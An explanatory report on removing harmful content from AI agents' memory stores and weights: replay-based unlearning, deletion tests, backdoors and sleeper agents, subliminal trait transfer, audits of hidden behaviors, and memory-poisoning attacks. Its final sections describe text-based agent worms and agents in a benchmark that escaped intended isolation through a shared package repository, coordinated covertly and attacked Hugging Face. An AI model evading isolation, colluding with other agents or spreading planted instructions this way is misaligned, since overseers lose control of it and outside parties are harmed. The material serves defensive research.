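Deleting an entry from the memory store does not change the running session's transcript, summaries of earlier turns, unfinished plans or KV cache, which stores the model's calculations on text it has already read. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose "execution-state unlearning" to remove the entry's influence from all of these. They require the purged agent to behave like an otherwise identical agent that never saw the entry.

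They describe a session as a series of steps:

Sₖ = F(Sₖ₋₁, oₖ)

Here Sₖ is everything the agent holds after step k, and oₖ is the new input at that step, such as a message, a retrieved entry or a tool result. F is the model and the software around it. The session has T steps, and the bad item arrives at step t. The twin receives the same inputs, except that its oₜ lacks the bad item. A purge is exact if it turns the agent's final state into the twin's.

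Everything before step t is clean. The agent and its twin start in the same state and receive the same inputs up to step t − 1, so they reach the same state, which the operator can reuse unchanged.

Everything from step t onward is suspect because at each step the model reads its whole current state, which now includes the item or something computed from it. A plan made five steps later may have nothing to do with the item, but proving this would require a record of which words influenced the model's output, and ordinary logs don't contain one.

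The remedy is to restore the state from step t − 1 and repeat the rest of the session without the item. This takes

T − t + 1

steps. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no exact method can use fewer if all it can do is read saved records and run the agent forward. Every saved state from step t onward belongs to the contaminated history, and each run of the agent advances the clean history by only one step.

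In a session of 200 steps, repairing the damage from an item that entered at step 150 takes 200 − 150 + 1 = 51 steps. For an item that entered at step 20, the repair takes 181 steps, only 19 fewer than a full reset. Most of those 181 steps are due to finding the item late. If the operator had noticed it at step 30, the repair would have taken 11 steps.

The same reasoning applies loosely to a memory store shared by many sessions. Anything a session wrote after loading a bad entry is suspect, and so is anything later sessions wrote after loading that text. A session that loaded neither the entry nor any text derived from it had no contact with the entry through the store, even if it ran last. A record of what each session loaded can therefore save the operator a lot of repeated work.

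Replay also makes the conflict over keeping evidence worse. To replay a session, the operator needs its recorded inputs, including the one that contained the bad item, and this record is another copy to clean afterwards.

### What deletion, instructions and redaction left behind

Yao and colleagues compared replay with simpler methods in 280 test sessions. They used three small open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and took the main results from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often, in percent, the item still appeared in the agent's answer, a tool call or a new memory.

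| Method | Facts loaded from memory | Identifiers returned by tools | Office, banking and travel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| Delete the memory record | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38 | 72 | 0 |
| Remove the source, keep derived text | 84 | 94 | 39 |
| Replay without the item | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the record didn't change the leakage, because the session still held the item in its answers, summaries, plans and cache. Telling the agent to forget the item appeared to work on the office, banking and travel tasks only because the test question there never called for it. When the researchers used six probes, the agent revealed the item in every session tested. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was enough to reveal the item in 87% to 100% of cases.

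Cutting only the item's own words out of the cache also worked poorly. The agent still leaked the item in up to 93% of sessions. Its actions ended up further from the twin's than if nothing had been cut, because the cut damaged the surrounding state.

Another test examined what the agent did rather than what it said. A user asked the agent to avoid one provider, then withdrew the preference. The agent later had to choose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one.

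| Method | Agent avoided the provider |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, delete the record or tell the agent to forget | 100% |
| Remove the source, keep derived text | 80% |
| Replay without the item | 32% |
| Full reset | 32% |

The agent never mentioned the old preference under any method, so a search for leaked text would have found no problem with any of them. Even an agent that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time, so the withdrawn preference accounts for about 48 of the 80 percentage points.

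When the researchers supplied the provider's name in advance and redacted it from every text, including summaries, the agent avoided the provider 35% of the time, close to the clean rate. Without the name, the same method left the rate at 100%. An operator can therefore redact a password or an account number fairly safely, but would struggle to list every way an agent might express the refund rule.

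Replay recomputed about 133 tokens (short pieces of text) per session, compared with 1,235 for a full reset. Most of that reduction came from ordinary caching of the clean part, since a reset with caching recomputed only 202 tokens. The rest depended on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the item. The test setup supplied this information, and half of the later steps were unrelated by design. When every later step depended on the item, replay recomputed as many tokens as a cached reset.

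The guarantee of an exact match rests on three assumptions:

- The model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, or the operator fixes the source of randomness.
- Apart from the removed item, later inputs would have been the same in the twin's session. This can hold for a tool's results, but a person might have written something different if the agent had never brought up the item.
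- The agent caused no irreversible effects outside the session after step t.

The last assumption will often fail for an agent that does real work. Once the agent adopts the refund rule, it pays customers, and replay restores the agent's state but not the company's balance. The operator has to list such actions from the logs and correct them separately. The bound doesn't depend on model size, but the leakage rates might, because larger models could be better or worse at reconstructing an item from traces.

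### Conclusions an agent can reach again

After replay, an agent could still infer the missing fact from others that remain. *MemCut* (2026) measured how much such inference can recover, using 456 facts and several memory systems. The researchers deleted the entry that disclosed each fact, along with everything derived from it. The assistant's own answers became less accurate, falling in one system from 91–95% correct to 57–60%. But the fact could still be recovered from the rest of the store in 85% to 99% of cases, because hints were scattered across other sessions. Only 1.8% of the evidence came from the same session as the disclosure.

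A wider deletion still left 48% to 86% of the facts recoverable, although ten well-chosen deletions could have removed all the labeled evidence for any one fact. Summaries can't be the only reason, because about 60% of the facts were still recoverable from one of the systems that stores only the original messages.

These purges could still meet the standard that Yao and colleagues set, because a twin that never saw the disclosure could have drawn the same conclusion from the same hints. When the aim is to stop unwanted behavior, deleting the refund rule and its derivatives removes that rule's influence, but the agent may learn the rule again if the store also holds forty records of well-rated refunds. To prevent this, the operator would have to remove or amend accurate records, or add an explicit rule about when the company pays refunds.

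### Selective deletion, rollback or a full wipe

The choice of remedy depends mainly on how well the operator knows when the entry arrived and what came from it.

| Remedy | When it suits | What it loses | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective deletion | The store has reliable links from entries to derived items | Little | Derived items with no recorded link |
| Rollback | The entry date is clear but the links are poor | Every good entry since that date | An earlier point of entry, and copies outside the store |
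| Rollback and replay | The operator has all the recorded inputs and the agent caused no lasting outside effects | Computing time | Human replies that would have been different |
| Full wipe | The entry date is unknown, or most of the store is suspect | Everything the agent learned | Backups, instruction files and skills kept elsewhere |

An illustration with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A store gains 20 entries a day, and the operator discovers a bad entry after 30 days. In that time the store has gained 600 entries, and 15 of them derive from the bad one. A rollback removes all 15 but also discards about 585 others. Selective deletion keeps those, but if each derived entry has a 10% chance of lacking a link, the chance of finding all 15 is only

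0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

The operator can combine the two by deleting the entries with a link and quarantining the rest of the month's entries, so that any missed ones can't influence the agent. Reviewers can then release the safe entries, starting with those the agent needs most. Marking the bad entries invalid instead of deleting them is enough only if every search excludes marked entries.

A full wipe removes the company's safety rules along with everything else in the store. The operator should restore the rules from a protected copy before the agent starts work again.

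### When a user asks the agent to forget

Many users will try to purge a memory by asking the agent to forget it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 long conversations containing 135 such requests. The tests covered six memory systems and a model that kept the whole conversation in its context. No combination of system and model fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

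To pass, a system had to answer every question about a request correctly, resist every attempt to extract the information and still remember unrelated facts. This strict standard makes the systems look worse than some of the separate scores do, but those scores were also low. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 correctly treated the information as forgotten 8.5% of the time and resisted 4.7% of extraction attempts. LangMem reached 38% on forgetting but correctly answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts.

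Most of the systems never deleted anything in response to a request to forget something. A system that saves every message also saves the request, and a request such as "please forget that I had a routine physical examination" repeats the fact to be forgotten. Requests to replace one fact with another seemed to work better, because the two stronger models usually gave the new value. But the old value often survived, and probing revealed it.

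Xie and colleagues showed that an agent's confirmation is poor evidence of deletion. They deliberately never used a system's own delete command, so their results don't show how well those commands work. An operator should delete an entry through the store's own controls and then inspect the store.

### Acceptance tests

The operator should write the tests and decide what counts as a pass before starting the purge. The tests also need to detect the behavior beforehand, because an agent that never showed it will pass them afterwards. In a pilot with 16 chat histories, *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) found that the assistant recalled the target in only 10, and used those 10 for its main comparison. BEMULA handles this by pairing each conversation with a control that replaces the request to forget with small talk. A system earns credit for forgetting only if it remembers the fact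 in the control.

A reasonable set of tests would be:

| Test | What the tester does | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Asks about the entry in plain terms | The agent doesn't know it |
| Indirect probes | Asks for related facts, yes-or-no guesses, a list of what the agent knows, and what it was told to forget | No probe recovers the entry |
| Behavior | Gives the agent tasks that used to trigger the behavior | It acts as often as a clean agent does, within a margin set beforehand |
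| Unrelated memories | Asks about entries that should have survived | Answers are as accurate as before |

Testers should keep the agent's complete replies. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a benchmark of what persists after deletion, separates what a model disclosed from whether its reply had the right format. Otherwise, an automatic scorer could count a badly formatted reply as a failure to recall, even if it contained the deleted information.

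The behavior test compares the purged agent with a clean run. If the inputs are on record, the tester can produce that run by replaying them without the bad item. Otherwise, a fresh agent with a version of the store from before the entry is a fair substitute, although it will also lack any good entries added later. For the refund rule, the tester would give both agents the same customer complaints and count the refunds each one grants without being asked. If the purged agent still grants more than the clean one, it has probably kept some of the rule's influence, even if it answers that it has no such rule.

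Where the tester can see the model's word probabilities, a finer comparison is possible. The 16-history pilot measured how far the purged agent's predictions for the first token of its reply were from those of an agent that had never stored the exchange:

D = Σ P_clean(w) · log[P_clean(w) / P_purged(w)]

The sum runs over every token w in the model's vocabulary, and D is zero when the two sets of predictions match. Many commercial services don't reveal all these probabilities, so most operators will have to compare choices over many runs.

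The number of runs limits what a pass can establish. If the behavior should never occur and 100 independent runs show none, the true rate could still be about 3%. The tester needs more runs when a clean agent sometimes shows the behavior too. Suppose a clean agent avoids a provider 32% of the time, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, and the tester runs each agent 60 times. A difference of up to about 17 percentage points between the agents could be due to chance. With 600 runs each, that margin falls to about 5 points.

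The survey by Xu and colleagues recommends reporting how many routes were tested as well as how many passed. If an operator lists ten routes by which the entry could return, tests eight and finds that seven pass, the coverage is 80% and the pass rate across all ten is 70%. Reporting both figures keeps untested routes from being counted as safe, but neither figure shows whether the list was complete.

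An agent that passes the tests may fail them later if a backup restores a file or an old copy of the store reconnects. The unwanted behavior can also return from the model's weights or an outside source. The operator should repeat the tests after each index rebuild, restored backup or model change. Each time, the operator should test a copy of the agent that can't save anything, because the test questions describe the unwanted behavior and could become memory entries.

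## Whether text is easier to inspect and erase than weights

Deleting every entry in an agent's memory store will not stop unwanted behavior that comes from the model's weights. A defender should therefore find out whether the behavior comes from the memory or the weights before choosing a remedy.

### Running the task with and without the store

The basic diagnostic is to run the same task with the full store, with only the suspect entry removed, and with an empty store. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, the system prompt and the tools.

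| Harm with the full store | Harm without the suspect entry | Harm with an empty store | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The suspect entry |
| Yes | Yes | No | Other entries, perhaps derived from the suspect one |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The weights, or another input such as a tool description |

An agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so the tester should repeat each test many times and compare rates. Suppose harm occurs in 30 of 100 runs with the full store, 12 of 100 without the suspect entry, and 4 of 100 with an empty store. The entry then accounts for about 18 percentage points, the rest of the store for 8, and something outside the store for 4. This division is approximate because entries can reinforce or replace one another.

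An agent may misbehave with an empty store because emptying it removed a safety rule that the company had saved there, so the tester should load the rules in all three runs.

An agent that behaves well with an empty memory store may still have harmful weights. Training can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model reads a particular trigger, and a memory entry might contain that trigger. The entry would then seem to be the source of harm that came from the weights. A tester can check for this by loading the entry into an unrelated model. If the harm appears there too, the text is probably enough to cause it by itself. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because models differ in how readily they follow stored text.

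Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, automate the run without the suspect entry. Their software takes an event that has already caused harm and replays it once for each retrieved entry, leaving that entry out. The entry's influence is

I(m) = h(y) − h(y₋ₘ)

where y is the original output, y₋ₘ is the output without entry m, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The software adds up each entry's influence over all the harmful events. It then combines the total with a second score, which is higher for entries that contradict others on the same subject, and removes the entries that rank highest.

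The tests covered a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, each with three models, after an attacker had planted memory entries through ordinary conversation. Before the audit, attacks succeeded 50% to 83% of the time. Removing entries by replay alone lowered the success rate to 28% to 48%. Using both scores lowered it to zero in five of the six setups and to 10% in the sixth, although another table in the paper gives zero for that setup too. Deleting the same number of entries at random left the rate at 49% to 87%.

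These zeros depend on how the software weights the two scores. It gave 60% of the weight to replay. With 40% or 80% instead, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. An operator who doesn't know the right weighting in advance should expect some attacks to succeed.

The method also failed when planted entries made up about a quarter of the store, and 40% to 87% of attacks succeeded after the audit. Removing one planted entry changes little if others support the same action, so each one seems to have no influence.

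A tester can deal with some of this by leaving out groups of entries. If a single entry among 1,000 causes the harm, the tester can find it in about ten rounds by loading half of the remaining entries each time. If the harm needs two entries together, separating them could make it disappear from both halves, and the tester would have to try other groupings.

### Five tests for the two carriers

No published experiment appears to have put the same unwanted behavior into both a memory store and a model's weights, then compared how well defenders could find and remove it from each. The closest studies examine memory and weights together. In Wang and colleagues' *Agentic Unlearning*, cleaning only the memory left a medical agent able to answer most of the questions it was meant to forget. Raeesi and Roed (2026), cited in *AfterDeleteBench*, deleted facts from a model's external database and measured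 how many of the remaining correct answers came from the weights and how many from retrieval.

The comparison below therefore combines separate lines of research, and success rates from one column can't be set directly against rates from the other.

| Test | Text in a memory store | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the trait | A reviewer can read the entries, though a harmful one may look ordinary | An auditor has to infer the trait from the model's behavior or internal activity |
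| Attributing it to a source | The tester can replay a task without one entry and consult origin records | One trait can come from many training examples, and no record links them to it |
| Removing it | The operator deletes the entry and everything derived from it | The developer retrains the model, restores an earlier version or trains the trait away |
| Proving removal | The tester compares the agent with one that never loaded the entry | The ideal comparison is a model retrained without the data, which is rarely affordable |
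| Keeping other abilities | The weights and unrelated entries stay the same | Further training can damage unrelated abilities |

Text's clearest advantage over weights is that it is easier to remove and to prove removed. Its advantage for finding a trait is smaller than it looks, because reading a memory entry doesn't always reveal how it will affect the agent's behavior.

### How well auditors find traits in the weights

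The best recent measurement of audits comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country. At first, many of the models admitted to the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to.

An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used another model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, where its learned behavior was more likely to appear.

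Success depended heavily on how the researchers had instilled the behavior. When models had learned behaviors from documents describing those behaviors, the agent identified more than 80% of them with the best tool. The same tool helped only modestly with models trained on example conversations, and that benefit largely disappeared when the models were also trained not to confess using the stronger of two methods.

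Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best conversational tools. One tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence and still not help the audit, because the auditing agent used it too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess.

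A stronger investigator might do better, since Haiku 4.5 is no longer a leading model. But the scoring was generous. Every model tested also had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model.

Backdoors are harder to find by questioning the model, because it behaves normally until it meets the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors that survived ordinary safety training.

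Detection has improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that searches a model for memorized training examples and reconstructs likely triggers from them. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be around 20%. The scanner could also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and it was tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems.

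Other methods narrow an auditor's search to a subject without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a rebuilt sleeper-agent model whose trigger contains the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the behavior.

A backdoor written as a sentence in a memory file would be easier to find than one in weights, because a reader could see both the condition and the response. That advantage shrinks when the text looks like ordinary practice. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, a model rated many unsafe skills as likely to pass a normal review, and in Zhao and colleagues' study, the harmful effect came from entries that had nothing wrong in them.

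### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait in a model's weights is especially hard to trace to its source when the training data contains no sign of the trait. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a trait by training on another model's seemingly unrelated output.

In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything else, then train a "student" on the rest. The student, which started as a copy of the same model, then names the owl as its favorite animal more often, by 48 percentage points in Cloud and colleagues' tests.

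Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The adjustment that makes the student better at imitating the teacher's numbers can also give it the teacher's preference.

The transfer happens because training changes the student's weights. Loading the same text from a memory store doesn't change an agent's weights, so the agent cannot acquire a trait this way, although the text's meaning can still influence it. Subliminal learning becomes relevant to a memory store if a developer later trains a model on its contents.

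Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether ordinary prose could transmit a preference when the meaning of the text was fixed in advance. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. They kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness and that contained no words associated with the animal. A student model then trained on 10,000 examples.

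In a second version, the sentences criticized the teacher's favorite animal. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the student chose that animal than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences criticizing the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
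| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

A student could therefore learn to like dolphins from sentences about how unpleasant dolphins are. A second model checked the filtered paraphrases and rejected only about 2%, so a content filter would have approved nearly all the data.

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the researchers tested only one model, GPT-4.1 nano. No person systematically checked the paraphrases, so small differences in meaning could have survived. The preferences were also harmless, though Cloud and colleagues had earlier transmitted broadly harmful behavior through number lists.

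### Whether the effect depends on the training method

A few months later, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a common shortcut in training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are small matrices, r is their rank, and α sets the size of the addition. A higher rank lets training change the model in more ways. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

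The preference a student model picked up from its teacher also depended on the system prompt. A student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves named the wolf 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but 13% with no system prompt and 20% with a different one.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim about rank. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, varies with rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

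However, training all the weights also transmitted the preference when the researchers used far more data. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values made the transfer stronger, although developers might expect them to prevent side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favor simple solutions, and that a general preference may be simpler to learn than the details of many number lists. They reported each student's result at the learning rate that produced the strongest effect, so their figures show how large the transfer can be, not what a typical training run would produce.

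*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives further evidence that subliminal learning is not an artifact of LoRA. In a model that handles both images and text, the shift toward the teacher's trait weakened only slightly as the LoRA rank rose from 8 to 256. Students trained by updating all their weights also generated cats more often than the original model did.

The finding that traits depend on context has held up better, so a developer who tests a student model under only one system prompt could miss a trait that appears under another.

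### Describing the hidden trait in words

Readers can't see the trait in the data, so researchers have looked for ways to recover it by calculation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method for analyzing a dataset before training to try to describe the trait in plain language.

SALVE looks for the system prompt that best explains the data. If x is a request, such as a list of numbers to continue, and y is the teacher's answer, the method searches for the prompt s that minimizes the average of

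−log p(y | x, s)

where p is the probability that the original model, given s, would produce that answer. On average, no prompt can do better than the one the teacher actually had. This follows because the average equals a constant plus a measure of how far the model's answers under s differ from the teacher's, and that difference is zero for the teacher's own prompt.

Searching every possible sentence is impractical, so SALVE works in three steps:

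1. It learns a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of a written system prompt and makes the data as probable as possible.
2. It asks the model to put the soft prompt into words.
3. It builds the description one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best explain the data.

The recovered prompts named the right animal in 18 of 20 cases when the number lists came from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words was right in 7 cases, and seven other search methods were right in none. One prompt recovered from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

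SALVE also identified the animal in data that had little effect on the student in ordinary training. A positive result is therefore a warning about the data, but it does not prove that a student will acquire the trait. When Hu and colleagues changed the training method, students acquired preferences from those datasets. When they diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE still identified the animal as long as the mixture affected the student.

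SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its trait by altering its internal activity instead of prompting it. A short description may not capture everything that training can change. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of commercial services usually lack.

SALVE attributes a trait to a dataset but doesn't identify the examples responsible. Replaying a task without one memory entry locates the source of a behavior more precisely, as long as other entries don't produce the same behavior.

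### Removing a trait nobody has named

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for the trait in the weight changes that training causes. Its method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher, each on a different task. It trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change.

The method assumes that the trait affects every copy in nearly the same way, while the skills needed for each task vary. It therefore looks for a direction of change with a large average and little variation:

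û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S measures how the changes vary between datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait.

Dividing the average change by its variance makes a consistent change stand out from a larger but more variable one. Suppose that three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but the average divided by the variance is about 150 for the trait and 0.5 for the skill.

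Egan and colleagues used ten tasks, including writing code, solving math problems and summarizing news. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's weights. When they subtracted the right amount, the animal preference fell to the level of the original model and the student did the task about as well as before, though they did not measure performance on the coding task.

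They could also discover what the trait was by greatly exaggerating the change. The model then mentioned the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about a capital city. An auditor can notice this without already suspecting a particular trait.

STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher had no hidden trait, so a person has to check what the direction does. It can miss a trait that affects only some tasks or appears only after a trigger. The researchers have tested it only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model with small adapters. Still, the results show that developers can sometimes remove a trait from the weights without knowing what it is and without losing the skill they wanted.

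### Whether unlearned behavior comes back

Most machine unlearning methods train the model further. A typical method penalizes the model for reproducing what it should forget and rewards it for keeping everything else. This can stop the model from giving an answer while leaving the information needed to produce it in the weights.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that this happens often. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. According to *EvoMU* (2026), further training on harmless data can also restore the information, as can quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. A developer might do either for ordinary reasons, long after the model passed its tests.

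*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why training on harmless data can bring back unlearned answers. Unlearning may make the answers less likely but leave intact the structure the model formed when it first learned them. Training on loosely related examples can then make the answers likely again. The theory covers only information learned in fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain cases where the model learned the information in its original training.

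These studies mainly concern information, so their findings might not apply to a habit such as granting refunds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a specialized form of training improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. This training makes the model behave well even when someone deliberately disturbs its internal activity. The 2024 sleeper-agents result therefore shows that ordinary safety training is unreliable for removing backdoors, not that removal is impossible.

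Pushing a model harder to forget also tends to make it less useful in general, which *EvoMU* describes as a recurring problem.

Deleting memory entries can't damage the weights. It may still remove something useful, but the operator can see exactly what was lost and restore it from a copy. A developer who retrains a model may not discover a lost ability until a user needs it.

### What would count as proof

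For weights, the standard of exact removal is a model trained from the beginning without the unwanted data. Xu and colleagues define unlearning as exact if

distribution of U(θ, D_f) = distribution of A(D \ D_f)

where θ is the original weights, D is the training data and D_f is the part to forget. A is the training process and U is the unlearning method. Both sides are distributions because training involves chance. Matching answers on a list of test questions isn't enough, because the two models could still differ on other questions.

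Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large model just to check a deletion. They often can't specify D_f either, because a trait may come from training records that nobody has identified. In subliminal learning, even someone who read all the data wouldn't know which parts to leave out. If D_f is incomplete, the retrained model might have the trait too.

For text, the equivalent standard is an agent that never loaded the entry, and an operator with full records can reproduce that agent exactly by replay, under certain assumptions. *AfterDeleteBench* tests deletion against this standard. It gives one agent an invented secret, builds a summary of its memory and then deletes the original record. A second agent goes through the same steps without ever receiving the secret. The benchmark measures

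ΔRec = Rec(exposed, then deleted) − Rec(never exposed)

where Rec is the share of secrets that the tester recovers exactly.

With Qwen2.5-7B, one direct question recovered about two-thirds of the deleted secrets because the summary had survived deletion. Agents that had never received the secrets revealed none. In another test, no complete copy of any secret remained, but its parts were stored separately with a rule for combining them. Three small models reconstructed 62% to 99% of these secrets.

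When the software removed or rebuilt every summary derived from the deleted record, the secret could no longer be recovered in the settings tested. That result depended on the researchers supplying a complete account of what each summary was derived from, and the experiment tested exact codes rather than general habits. It still shows an advantage of text, because the researchers could, without training a model, create a matching agent for every secret that had not been exposed to it.

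### One known object and many stores

Weights have the advantage of usually being a single set of files at a known location, which an operator can identify by a hash and replace as a whole. If a developer finds a trait in a new version of a model, the developer can remove it completely by returning to a version from before the trait appeared.

Removal can be just as simple when the trait came from a LoRA adapter. The adapter is added to the original weights, W₀, so removing it restores them exactly. The model also loses everything else it learned through the adapter, much as a memory rollback discards good entries. If the developer has merged the adapter into the weights, undoing the merge requires a saved copy of either the adapter or the original model.

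Text memory is easier to inspect than weights only if the defender can access it. A memory store is often spread over several places, and a customer may not be allowed to see all of them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy in commercial agents, distinguishes memory that users can view from internal memory that may remain hidden.

Hidden memory can also invalidate the diagnostic at the start. If a tester clears the visible entries but the service still loads internal ones, the unwanted behavior will continue and the weights will seem responsible. A tester who can't confirm that every store is empty should repeat the run with a new account, or call the same model directly without the memory service.

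## Where the advantage of readable text fails

A purge is fully effective only if the defender can find and control every copy of the harmful content, the content is still text, and the agent can't learn it again from somewhere else. Each of these conditions can fail even when the defender carries out every step correctly.

### Copies in other people's agents

An agent that exchanges messages with other agents can leave its text in their memory stores. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied how harmful text can spread this way. Only text moves between the agents, whereas an ordinary computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines. One agent reads the text in a message and saves it. A scheduled task later loads it, and the agent posts a version of it in a shared channel, where another agent reads it and does the same.

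Zha and Wang write the dangerous sequence as

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

W(f) is a write of untrusted content to a file f, R(f) is a later read that puts the file into the model's context, and A is a high-risk action such as messaging another agent. The symbol ≺ means "happens before". These events can occur in different sessions, so checking each session separately may miss the connection between them.

The researchers tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes. On all three, the text persisted, loaded again later and spread through a chain of three agents, with no human action after the first message. It also spread through a chain that crossed from one framework to another. The paper reports these outcomes only as successes or failures. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the harmful text 100% of the time,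 including along a chain of agents. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so the true rate could be lower. Both models are older, and newer ones may respond differently.

This kind of spread makes the order of a purge important. If two agents share a channel and an operator cleans one while the other still holds the text, the second agent's next scheduled message can put the text back. The operator has to close the channel, clean both agents and then reopen it. If another company owns the second agent, the operator can only block its messages.

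A clean store doesn't prove that an agent has stopped spreading the text, either. When the researchers removed one framework's permission to write files, its agent could no longer save the text but still passed it on.

The best available response is to protect the defender's own agents from text that comes back. Zha and Wang's defense, RTW-A, labels files that contain untrusted content or anything the agent wrote after reading it. It blocks labeled files from loading while the agent has high-risk powers. It also locks core configuration files, keeps free-form notes out of trusted memory, and restricts what the agent can do after it reads outside material. In tests on one of the frameworks, RTW-A blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated.

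Zha and Wang also prove that the full sequence can't occur in agents that run the RTW-A defense, provided that the software controls every relevant read and every high-risk action. The proof also assumes that the software denies high-risk actions after an agent reads untrusted content. The policy allows some of these actions with approval, however, so a careless approval could restart the spread.

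The restrictions also affect ordinary work, because an agent that reads a web page and takes notes can't load those notes and keep its full powers until something other than the model has cleared them. Zha and Wang report that ordinary work continued, but give no measurements of how much the defense slowed or limited it.

The researchers ran every agent themselves, and they copied text into existing agents rather than moving a whole agent to a new machine. An agent that copied itself elsewhere would take its memory store with it, and purging the original store would leave the copy intact. A provider could stop a copy that relied on a hosted model by closing its account, but stopping one that ran on downloaded weights would require gaining control of the machine.

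### An unsanctioned message board

Agents can also create a store that isn't on the defender's list. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into test programs. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they installed software from a shared package repository and discovered that they could leave messages there.

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its two investigators worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. They confirm that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

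The board let one agent inherit another's work. The agent that started it had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked for its notes. The first agent sent a file of findings, and the new agent decided it didn't need to repeat an inspection the first had done. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

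Clearing an individual agent's memory would not have stopped this. An agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in, sometimes reset and returned the agent to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board.

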